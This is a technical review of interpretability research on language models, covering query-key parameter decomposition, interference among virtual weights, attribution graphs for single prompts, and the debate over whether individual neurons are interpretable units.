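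The method explains attention scores, but the softmax makes each token's share of attention depend on the other tokens' scores too. Suppose a head can attend to five tokens. One has a score of 3 and the rest have 0, so it receives 83% of the attention. If a second token also scores 3, the first one's share falls to 47%, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to find which of them matter.

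Another limitation is that the method still explains each head separately. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it doesn't divide an attention layer into working parts that span multiple heads.

### Splitting the query and key matrices

Parameter decomposition gives a similar sum, but it splits the weights instead of the activations. In the four-layer model, the query matrix outputs 768 numbers, 128 for each of the six heads. Each query subcomponent detects one direction, V_Q, and outputs one vector, U_Q, whose six segments go to the six heads. Key subcomponents work the same way, so one subcomponent can affect every head in the layer.

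Leaving out the small remainder Δ, the query and key for head h are

q = Σ_c (V_Q,c·x) U_Q,c^h

k = Σ_d (V_K,d·y) U_K,d^h

where x is the input at the current position, y is the input at the earlier one, and U^h is the segment of U that goes to head h. Their dot product is the attention score:

q·k = Σ_c Σ_d (V_Q,c·x) (U_Q,c^h·U_K,d^h) (V_K,d·y)

Each term in an attention score comes from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The term is large when the query subcomponent responds to the current token, the key subcomponent responds to the earlier token, and the vectors they write are well aligned in that head. The second layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, so every score in that layer is a sum over 720 pairs.

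The model also has to take distance into account. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, which replaces the middle factor with

U_Q,c^h·R_τ U_K,d^h

where R_τ is a rotation that depends on the offset τ, the number of positions between the two tokens. To see the effect, suppose the two vectors have length 1, lie in a plane that turns by 30° per token, and line up exactly at an offset of 1:

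| Offset in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −1 |

This pair favors the previous token, whatever that token is. With only one rotation speed, the pattern would repeat every 12 tokens. The model uses many speeds at once, so a pair can favor recent tokens without this repetition.

### A previous-token mechanism shared by several heads

The clearest example in the four-layer model is the tendency to attend to recent tokens. In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads also attend to it substantially. Someone analyzing the model head by head would probably call the first one the previous-token head and focus less on the others.

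Bushnaq and colleagues traced previous-token behavior to one query subcomponent, important on 96.7% of tokens, and one key subcomponent, important on 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in the head that shows this behavior most strongly, but also have substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, their alignment is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative further back.

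Large weights in several heads don't prove that those heads use them, but experiments that removed parts of the computation suggest they do. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. On individual prompts, subtracting only this pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. The second result is more specific evidence for the pair, because removing the whole query subcomponent also removes its interactions with every other key.

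Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to average attention. The others may still matter, because a subcomponent that affects attention on only 1% of tokens can change an average over all tokens by at most 0.01.

Several heads may share the previous-token pattern because each can move only a limited amount of information. A head with 128 dimensions can read at most 128 independent directions from a stream with 768 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads read from largely different directions, overlapping about as much as random matrices would. This weakly suggests that together they copy more of the previous token's information than one head could.

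The same query subcomponent also has a second role, in which it interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words, and is important on 16% of tokens. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. Information about these boundaries could help the model close a bracket or continue a list. A researcher therefore can't describe what a query subcomponent does without knowing which key subcomponents it interacts with.

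### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

A rarer mechanism in the same layer helps the model recognize phrases such as "it is unusual" and "there is a problem". One query subcomponent responds to "is", "seems", "remains" and similar verbs. It interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

The query subcomponent responds to most of these verbs, including "is" in "she is", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. A query affects attention only if it has a key to match, so the subcomponent's importance at one position depends on the text at another. Without a matching key, removing the subcomponent changes little, however strongly it responds to the verb.

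This mechanism is spread across fewer heads than the previous-token one. Most of the query subcomponent's weight is in one head, with a smaller amount in a second and very little in the others.

It also makes mistakes that a reader wouldn't expect from the label "it is detector". A verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether a later layer or a larger model would have a cleaner version. The evidence is weaker than for the previous-token pair, because it comes mainly from the weights and inspecting selected prompts.

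### How many dimensions does a match need?

Each pair of subcomponents multiplies one number from the current token (the query number) by one number from the earlier token (the key number). This is enough to connect a verb with "it", but not to check whether two tokens are the same. One pair can make at most two tokens match themselves best, because every token with a positive query number scores highest with the token that has the largest key number, and every token with a negative query number scores highest with the token that has the smallest.

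If tokens were arranged around a circle, two dimensions would let any number of them match themselves, but with thousands of tokens, neighbors would have almost identical scores. A reliable induction head therefore needs many more dimensions. Christensen and Smith's toy model avoided this problem because it always looked for the same special token, so one query and one key subcomponent were enough in its second layer.

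In language models, a decomposition can represent general matching as a sum of many query-key pairs, but this makes the description of a simple rule, "find the same token", long. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't accurately reconstruct attention patterns from one-dimensional query and key features with a reasonable number of active features. The useful features they found performed narrower kinds of induction, such as on surnames or on syllables that start with C or K.

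Other kinds of matching may be simpler. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) found interpretable, low-dimensional components for semantic categories and for keeping track of which items belong together. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding low-dimensional features that cause heads to attend to particular tokens.

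Luger and colleagues describe a possible exception, a head that helps choose answers to multiple-choice questions. It also finds relevant content in dialogue and in sentiment classification, using different features each time. The "correct answer" feature and other features that mark relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions. The researchers' best guess is that the head does one general job that needs many dimensions. If so, splitting it into one-dimensional pieces would make each piece easier to describe but hide what the pieces have in common.

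### Circuits that are always active

Neither VPD's frequency loss nor its removal tests can separate circuits that the model needs on nearly every token. If several subcomponents in a matrix are important on every token, training never removes any of them. The reconstruction losses then depend only on their sum, so many different ways of splitting that sum give the same losses.

The always-active query subcomponent, which takes part in attention to both recent tokens and syntax boundaries, may be an example. The model could have a separate query circuit for each, with both circuits reading the same direction but writing different ones. Their sum would still be a single rank-one piece, as in ping-pong superposition, and the losses would favor keeping them together. The decomposition therefore can't show whether the model has one general query circuit or two that share an input direction.

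### Links between positions

A query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that work together are often important at different positions. In "it is", the key matters at "it" and the query at "is". The clustering procedure of Bushnaq and colleagues misses such pairs because it compares importances only at the same position. Under its cost formula, each group costs s(log₂ k + αr), for s positions, k groups and r pieces. If each of two pieces is important at 100 positions, and the small change in k is ignored, the costs are:

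| | Kept separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Never important at the same position | 200 log₂ k + 200α | 200 log₂ k + 400α |
| Always important at the same positions | 200 log₂ k + 200α | 100 log₂ k + 200α |

Merging the two halves of the "it is" detector therefore increases the penalty, even though neither half does much without the other. The penalty drops for two subcomponents that are active everywhere, even if they are unrelated.

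Links can also run through several layers. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to respond to a mismatch between countries, but no one could tell from the word "a" or the head's own weights where the information about Zambia came from.

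Bushnaq and colleagues did not study interactions between attention layers. Cao and colleagues did, in GPT-2 small, after training their method on 72 matrices together. They examined a known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Components in two earlier heads, which respond to repeated names and to induction, were among the strongest inputs to a later head that helps the model avoid repeating "John". Removing one query and key pair from the later head's original weights strongly reduced its attention to the repeated name. Some components were still coarse. For example, one responded to any token after a name, while the circuit seems to need one that responds only to the token after "John".

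VPD did about as badly on attention in the larger Qwen-3-8B as it had on Gemma-2-2B. In the odd-one-out test on one of Qwen's attention output matrices, VPD's components scored 22%, close to chance, while those of Cao and colleagues scored 57%. Ignoring weak importances had helped VPD on the four-layer model, but VPD stayed near chance on the larger models even with this change.

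## Once the parts are known, can the connections between them be read?

A researcher with a correct list of a model's parts would still need to know how the parts affect one another. Most of these connections run through the residual stream.

Researchers call the dot product that connects two transcoder features a virtual weight, because the model doesn't store it anywhere. It appears only when someone multiplies the matrices that lie between the two features. For cross-layer features, Ameisen and colleagues add up everything the earlier feature has written before the later one reads the stream:

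V = (d₁ + d₂ + …)·e

Here each d is a vector that the earlier feature writes, and e is the direction that the later feature detects. Virtual weights are the same for every input, so they could in principle describe the whole model at once. Dunefsky and colleagues used them this way to find the tokens that activate a feature for Polish surnames.

### Connections the model never needed

Virtual weights are hard to interpret because every feature has one to nearly every later feature, including features it has nothing to do with. Suppose 4,096 features write to a stream with 256 dimensions and another 4,096 read from it. There are 16.8 million virtual weights between them, but only 2.1 million numbers determine them all, so training can't set each one separately. If the directions were random and had length 1, none of these connections would serve any purpose, but a typical virtual weight would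 still be about 0.06 in size, and the largest would be about 0.33.

The pentagon model, which only has to copy its five features, shows the same thing on a small scale. If the five directions have length 1, its virtual weights are:

| Connection | Number | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|
| From a feature to itself | 5 | 1 |
| Between neighbors on the pentagon | 10 | 0.31 |
| Between features further apart | 10 | −0.81 |

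Only the first five connections help with this task. The other 20 are interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. The same kind of noise from idle circuits makes adversarial tests hard to interpret.

### What the toy model could detect

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference in their 2025 study. One compares each virtual weight with the weight the network would have if it had enough space. The other counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. Both take a lot of compute to apply to a large model, since the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

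The researchers trained two toy networks from different random seeds to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, then compared their virtual weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their one-layer language model.

Useful weights were easy to recognize in that toy because they were large. To make the problem more realistic, the researchers trained a network to imitate

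y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1)

where A connects 128 inputs to 128 outputs. They divided the inputs and outputs into eight blocks and allowed connections only within a block, with about 10% of the possible ones present. This gives roughly 200 real connections out of 16,384. When the network had to pass everything through 16 dimensions, the useful and harmful virtual weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

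Olah and colleagues then tested ways to find the useful weights with less compute, based on each weight's size, its average effect or how often the two features it connects were both active. These worked much better for keeping the weights that mattered most to the loss than for finding every useful weight.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reproduced this toy model, though they had to keep the compressing matrix fixed to get the same behavior. Their method learns a score for each virtual weight. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the highest-scoring weights and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. This accounts for weights that matter only in combination, which removing one weight at a time can miss. The learned scores separated useful weights from interference much better than the 2025 measures. Removing the lowest-scoring weights also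 gave a lower loss than the full network had, which shows that some virtual weights increase the loss, at least in the toy model.

However, a connection that looks accidental may still improve predictions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that interference from each one strengthens the other's signal. Natural text has many such features.

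The toy study also questions an assumption behind parameter decomposition, that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one line, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the weights would sum to 4 instead of 2. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but Olah and colleagues think this is less natural when features share weights only partly. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate intended connections from a known amount of interference.

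Whether to remove interference from an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Olah and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers checking a model's alignment could ignore interference, because it doesn't help the model. But interference affects the output, and it may be one reason tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool a network.

### Signs of interference in larger models

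Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in their 18-layer model that makes the model name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Even among the model's largest positive virtual weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in the roughly 150 million tokens the researchers checked.

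To filter out such connections, they multiplied each virtual weight by a statistic from real text:

V × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t)

where a_s is the activation of the earlier feature and a_t that of the later one. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the later feature is strongly active. A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if the earlier feature averages 4 when the later one is active. The top connections of the game feature made much more sense after this adjustment.

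The adjustment can also hide real connections. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection works. The adjustment also moved some tiny virtual weights to the top of the ranking because their features were very often active together, so the ranking partly reflected the text rather than the model's weights.

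Restricting the subject matter also reduced interference. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed a feature for answers ending in 5. The result covers only addition, and it doesn't show which connections the model could lose without harm.

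### Expanding a one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, made that test on a model small enough to examine thoroughly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and four attention heads. They described its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and then wrote out every virtual weight:

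| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to next-token scores | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to transcoder features | 21.0 |
| Transcoder features to next-token scores | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position to next-token scores, for four heads | 83.9 |
| Attended token or position to transcoder features, for four heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions to attention scores, for four heads | 104.9 |

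The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the original model's parameter count. With the transcoder's errors added back, the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original.

The researchers measured two properties of each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

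effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight contributes to each token's score, Var_p is the variance under the model's output probabilities p, and E is the average over the text. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to one token's score, this becomes

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the strength of the source and p is now the probability of that one token. A large weight has little effect if it leads to a token that the model considers very unlikely. At a single position with s = 1:

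| Virtual weight | Probability of the token | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.00008 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.105 |

The smaller weight is over 1,000 times as effective.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight, so a negative value means the weight is harmful. For the same kind of virtual weight, it is

E[ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·1]

where the last term counts only at positions where the token really comes next. Suppose w and s are both 1 and the token has a probability of 0.3. Without the weight, the probability would be about 0.14. Removing the weight therefore raises the loss by 0.79 nats when the token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 nats when it doesn't. The weight is helpful on average if the token comes next more than 21% of the time.

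### Why "IN" points to "utions"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the next-token scores leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" usually has little effect, because attention and the MLP keep the probability of "utions" low. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the top of the list contained plausible endings in capitals.

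This is unusually good evidence of interference in a model trained on text. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly trained dictionary can't have caused it.

The largest virtual weights were sometimes helpful. For example, those of one feature for Chinese text led to Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters. By contrast, the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages led to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moved these down the list, but some harmful weights stayed near the top.

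Connections that suppress a feature can matter more than those that excite it. For one feature, which is active on line breaks in blocks of code, the most effective virtual weights were negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. Attention to nearby code excites the feature on both whitespace and line breaks, and the negative weights suppress it on whitespace. The feature's largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text, but they explain little because a second set of position weights, which act through attention, nearly cancels them.

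### Most weights can go, but too many remain

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

These increases in loss are small. The trained model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for a model that gives every token the same probability, so a rise of 0.07 undoes only about 1.4% of that improvement. But the 50 million virtual weights left are 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of all the virtual weights, which is close to the original's number of parameters, predictions became much worse.

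With a better ranking, the researchers might be able to remove more weights, so they estimated how many are helpful. They measured 7,765 randomly chosen virtual weights on a billion tokens each, and 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. If the same share holds for the whole model, it has about 158 million helpful weights.

This percentage is less informative than it seems, because random measurement error alone could make about 44% of the sampled weights appear helpful. About 13% of them had no effect at all, and if the rest had no real effect either, about half of the rest would still appear helpful by chance. The stronger evidence is that tens of percent of the weights were helpful by a statistically significant margin, which amounts to tens of millions of weights in a single-layer model.

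In the sample, the most helpful 2.43% of weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% accounted for 99%. For the whole model, those shares are about 8 million and 45 million weights. Even 8 million is more than the original has, but that might be acceptable if each weight were easy to interpret.

Nobody has built this smaller model. Finding its weights would require measuring how helpful each of the 331 million is, which would take a lot of computation even here. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing most of them together could have a quite different effect. And 2.43% of the sample is only about 190 weights, so a few unusually helpful ones could shift the figure.

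### The search for a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that no way of ranking these virtual weights is likely to give a very sparse model. They think changing the basis (the set of units the weights connect) is more promising.

The basis matters because it affects how many connections are needed to describe a pattern. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Describing this token by token takes a million connections. With one unit for word endings and another for word beginnings, it takes 1,000 connections into the first unit, one between the two and 1,000 out of the second. Removing interference can't reduce the million connections, because all of them are helpful.

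The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet found such a basis for this model. Some of the density may also come from flaws in the current units. Turner and colleagues say that several of their transcoder features are polysemantic and that the attention heads probably are too. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and further training could have changed which weights were harmful.

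Parameter decomposition uses different units but doesn't avoid the problem. Its subcomponents also write to and read from the residual stream, so multiplying their directions gives virtual weights too, and Turner and colleagues expect similar interference among them.

Training can also limit the number of connections from the start. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes transcoders trained so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. All other connections are exactly zero, so no cutoff has to be chosen afterwards. In early results, reconstruction is worse with fewer connections.

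### Explaining one prompt at a time

Attribution graphs avoid most interference by describing a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by the earlier feature's activation, so an inactive feature has no influence, however large the weight. They also leave out later features that are inactive. The 18-layer model's largest dictionary has 10 million features and tens of trillions of possible pairs, but only about 88 features are active per token. A ten-token prompt therefore has about 880 active features and fewer than 400,000 pairs, and the researchers can remove most of those because they hardly affect the output.

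Interference can still appear in a graph when both ends of a connection are active. In "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "IN" is present and raises the score of "utions". A graph that traced this score would correctly include the connection, even though the connection is useless to the model.

Graphs also miss some useful connections. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. When the model answers a question about a famous person, the suppressed features are inactive and don't appear in the graph, even though their inactivity helps explain the answer. Researchers can find them by comparing the prompt with a similar one about an unknown person.

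Several groups have since built such graphs for open models. Neuronpedia reports that the results are generally sensible, with some missing or uninterpretable pieces.

### How a small model predicts "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues drew similar graphs for the subcomponents of their four-layer model. The influence of subcomponent b on a later subcomponent c is

g_b × a_b × (∂a_c/∂a_b)

where a is how strongly a subcomponent responds to its input and g is its causal importance. The derivative measures how much a_c would change if a_b changed slightly. It counts only direct effects. For example, if a small rise in b increases c by 2 units directly, and also increases a third subcomponent by 3, each of which adds 4 to c, the total effect is 2 + 3 × 4 = 14. The graph shows only the 2 between b and c, and gives the other steps their own connections.

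The graph for "The princess lost her crown" contains the 150 subcomponents that adversarial pruning kept. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest influences on the prediction of "her" back to the input.

The first path starts at "princess". Subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to the word and pass information about a female person to the fourth layer. There, attention moves it to the position of "lost", where an output subcomponent raises the score of "her". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so this step seems to be a general mechanism for copying information from the previous token, whatever that token is.

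The second starts at "lost". Subcomponents for verbs in the first layer's MLP influence one in the third layer's MLP that also responds to verbs. That one in turn influences another that is active before object pronouns, among other things. The third-layer verb subcomponent depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it responds strongly to the first "like", which is a verb, and only weakly to the second.

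Together these suggest that the verb makes a pronoun likely and the previous word determines its gender. Removing the fourth-layer output subcomponent from the original model changed its top prediction to "his", which supports the claim about gender.

The same analysis of "The prince lost his crown" suggests that "his" may be the model's default. The subcomponents that carry information from "prince" are less specific to gender than those for "princess", though they are active more often in text about men. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only six subcomponents selected for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This is weak evidence, and less convincing than the removal from the original model, because that small set fails under adversarial masks.

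The account is incomplete. One of the first-layer subcomponents that carry the female information is also active in scientific text, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the whole graph.

### A bracket that two layers help to close

In their other example, the model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". The graph shows information about the opening bracket moving to "v" through attention in the second, third and fourth layers. The second layer moves it partly through the general previous-token mechanism and partly through one for formatting boundaries. This information then helps activate a query in the third layer that attends to opening brackets and similar symbols. The two layers therefore work partly in sequence, which someone studying each layer separately could miss.

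Removing the third layer's attention output subcomponents from "v" in the original model lowered the probability of the closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.02 and raised that of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. This matches the effect of removing the MLP subcomponents that promote the angle bracket.

The graph also led to a prediction about different text. None of the queries seemed to require a comma before the current token, so the model might already predict a closing bracket after "u". It did, with a probability of 0.119. A successful prediction like this is better evidence than a graph that looks sensible.

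In the fourth layer, removing one attention output subcomponent nearly destroyed the prediction, while removing all the others in that layer only lowered the probability to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets the usual size of later activations. It strongly influences many parts of the model, but probably isn't much help in explaining how the model recognizes brackets.

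### Influence is not computation

An attribution graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on a prompt, but not the rule that connects them. Suppose a part receives inputs a and b, both equal to 1. It might compute a + b or ReLU(a + b − 1). In both cases, a small change in either input changes the output by the same amount, so the graph assigns each input an influence of 1. If b were 0, the first rule would give 1 and the second would give 0. The graph for the original prompt doesn't show that the second rule requires both inputs.

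Influence can also be misleading on the prompt itself. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and a subcomponent gives the first a score of 10 while the second has a score of 0. The first token receives 99.995% of the attention, so a small change in its score barely changes that share. The formula therefore gives the subcomponent an influence of about 0.0005 on the share, but removing the subcomponent would reduce it to 50%.

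Ameisen and colleagues partly avoid these problems because their graphs describe a simpler model, the local replacement model. In this model, a feature's input is exactly the sum of the influences on it plus a constant, and the feature is active if this sum passes a threshold. The rule is known, but only for the replacement model, which fixes attention patterns and error terms for one prompt. On 20 prompts, the influence between features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. This is reasonably good agreement, though it measures whether the graph ranks effects correctly, not whether it predicts their size.

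With parameter decomposition, the parts belong to the original network, but the rules connecting them are harder to state. Many subcomponents can feed the same neuron, whose nonlinearity makes each one's effect depend on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the model's output from their graphs alone. Their preliminary study of the MLPs suggests that subcomponents interact more simply than they could in the worst case. They suspect this is because VPD's training requires parts that can be removed independently, which would be hard if the parts interacted in complicated ways. They have not yet worked out the rules for a complete prediction, even one as short as "her".

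## Are neurons good enough units after all?

Transcoder features and subcomponents both come from an extra round of training, so researchers have to show that each one reflects something in the original model. Neurons avoid this problem because they are the model's own parts, and their contributions add up to the MLP's output with no reconstruction error. Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, which most attributed to superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives this explanation.

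A month earlier, Nick Cammarata, who had helped build the case against neurons, withdrew it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, the company behind VPD. He argues that he and others misread the early evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

### A second look at the early evidence

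Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Its best-known polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape shared by both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. If he is right, the neuron responds to a single feature and only looked polysemantic because people described the images by their subjects.

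In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that became the original example of superposition. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. To see how that could work, suppose two dog neurons each fire at strength 1 for their own breed, and both fire at strength 1 for a car. A later neuron that computes

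ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

would output 0 for either breed alone and 1 for a car. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads the combination, so it can't be a way of storing cars. He also knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata has a different explanation for InceptionV1's last layer, where he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. He blames faults in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made them look even less interpretable. When he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific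 cars.

The retraining experiment is good evidence about InceptionV1 because it kept the model's size and training data the same. A shortage of neurons therefore can't by itself explain why the original was so hard to interpret. The experiment is weaker evidence about language models, which have a different architecture and may have far more to represent.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), sparse autoencoders split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into more specific features. How strongly this supports superposition depends on whether the features that share a neuron are related, because an autoencoder with enough units could also split a general car neuron into kinds of car.

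### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata thinks neurons are usually good enough units. He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one thing and then extends to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might find no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself", since those two letters never appear side by side in the phrase.

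A neuron can also seem polysemantic because the observer doesn't know the concept it represents. A participant in the discussion of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives entropy as an example. Entropy increases when two different gases mix and in other situations that look quite different, so a person who had never heard of entropy might think a unit tracking it responded to several unrelated things.

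This kind of explanation can be too flexible, because a determined observer can find some relation between almost any two things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to HTTP requests, Korean text and other things with no obvious common theme. Their example of a model with a single on-off neuron also shows that a neuron may respond to unrelated situations because doing so lowers the loss. We don't need superposition or recursive generalization to explain such a case.

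### What the 90% figure counts

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He contrasts these estimates with two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

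A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many current models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the input x:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two input vectors. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, which changes large positive numbers very little and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that the two readings have four possible combinations of signs, which sometimes have quite different functions:

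| Gate reading g·x | Other reading u·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

A neuron with two clear poles can therefore have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. These neurons can still be readable, but there may be up to twice as many things to describe as there are neurons.

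The percentage also depends on how much of a neuron's weak activity one includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata's tool used only earlier text, so it marked some of this neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. He warns against treating any single score as precise.

The audit needs a control for generous interpretations. Researchers could mix texts that activate two different neurons and ask the same judge whether the mixed texts share a theme. If the judge often found one, the 90% figure would mean little. A group that posts as inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test the claim.

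### What pruning costs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up the essay in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, and a shared expert processes every token. At each layer and token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the experts chosen by the router and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

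By comparison, leaving on only the subcomponents VPD identified as important raised the loss of its much smaller model by about 8.5%. But that test also covered attention, while Tigges and colleagues left attention and the shared expert intact.

The test also removed all the weak activations together. Weak activations could cancel one another, like the parts that contribute +3 and −3, so removing only some of them might do more damage. The study shows that the model can predict text well without its weak activations, which is a weaker standard than being able to remove any combination of them.

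Average loss may also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning by using double-negative activations, presumably those in the last row of the table above, where both readings are negative. These activations are usually weak, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations would tend to remove them even if reasoning depended on them.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the result holds for other models. The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token uses all the neurons. In each dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

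| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number matters more than the share to someone who wants to read a model's computation on a token, because nobody can read 286,000 activations for every token, even if each has a clear label. But many may contribute only slightly to a given prediction, so an explanation of one prediction could be much shorter. Earlier work by the research group Transluce found that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful.

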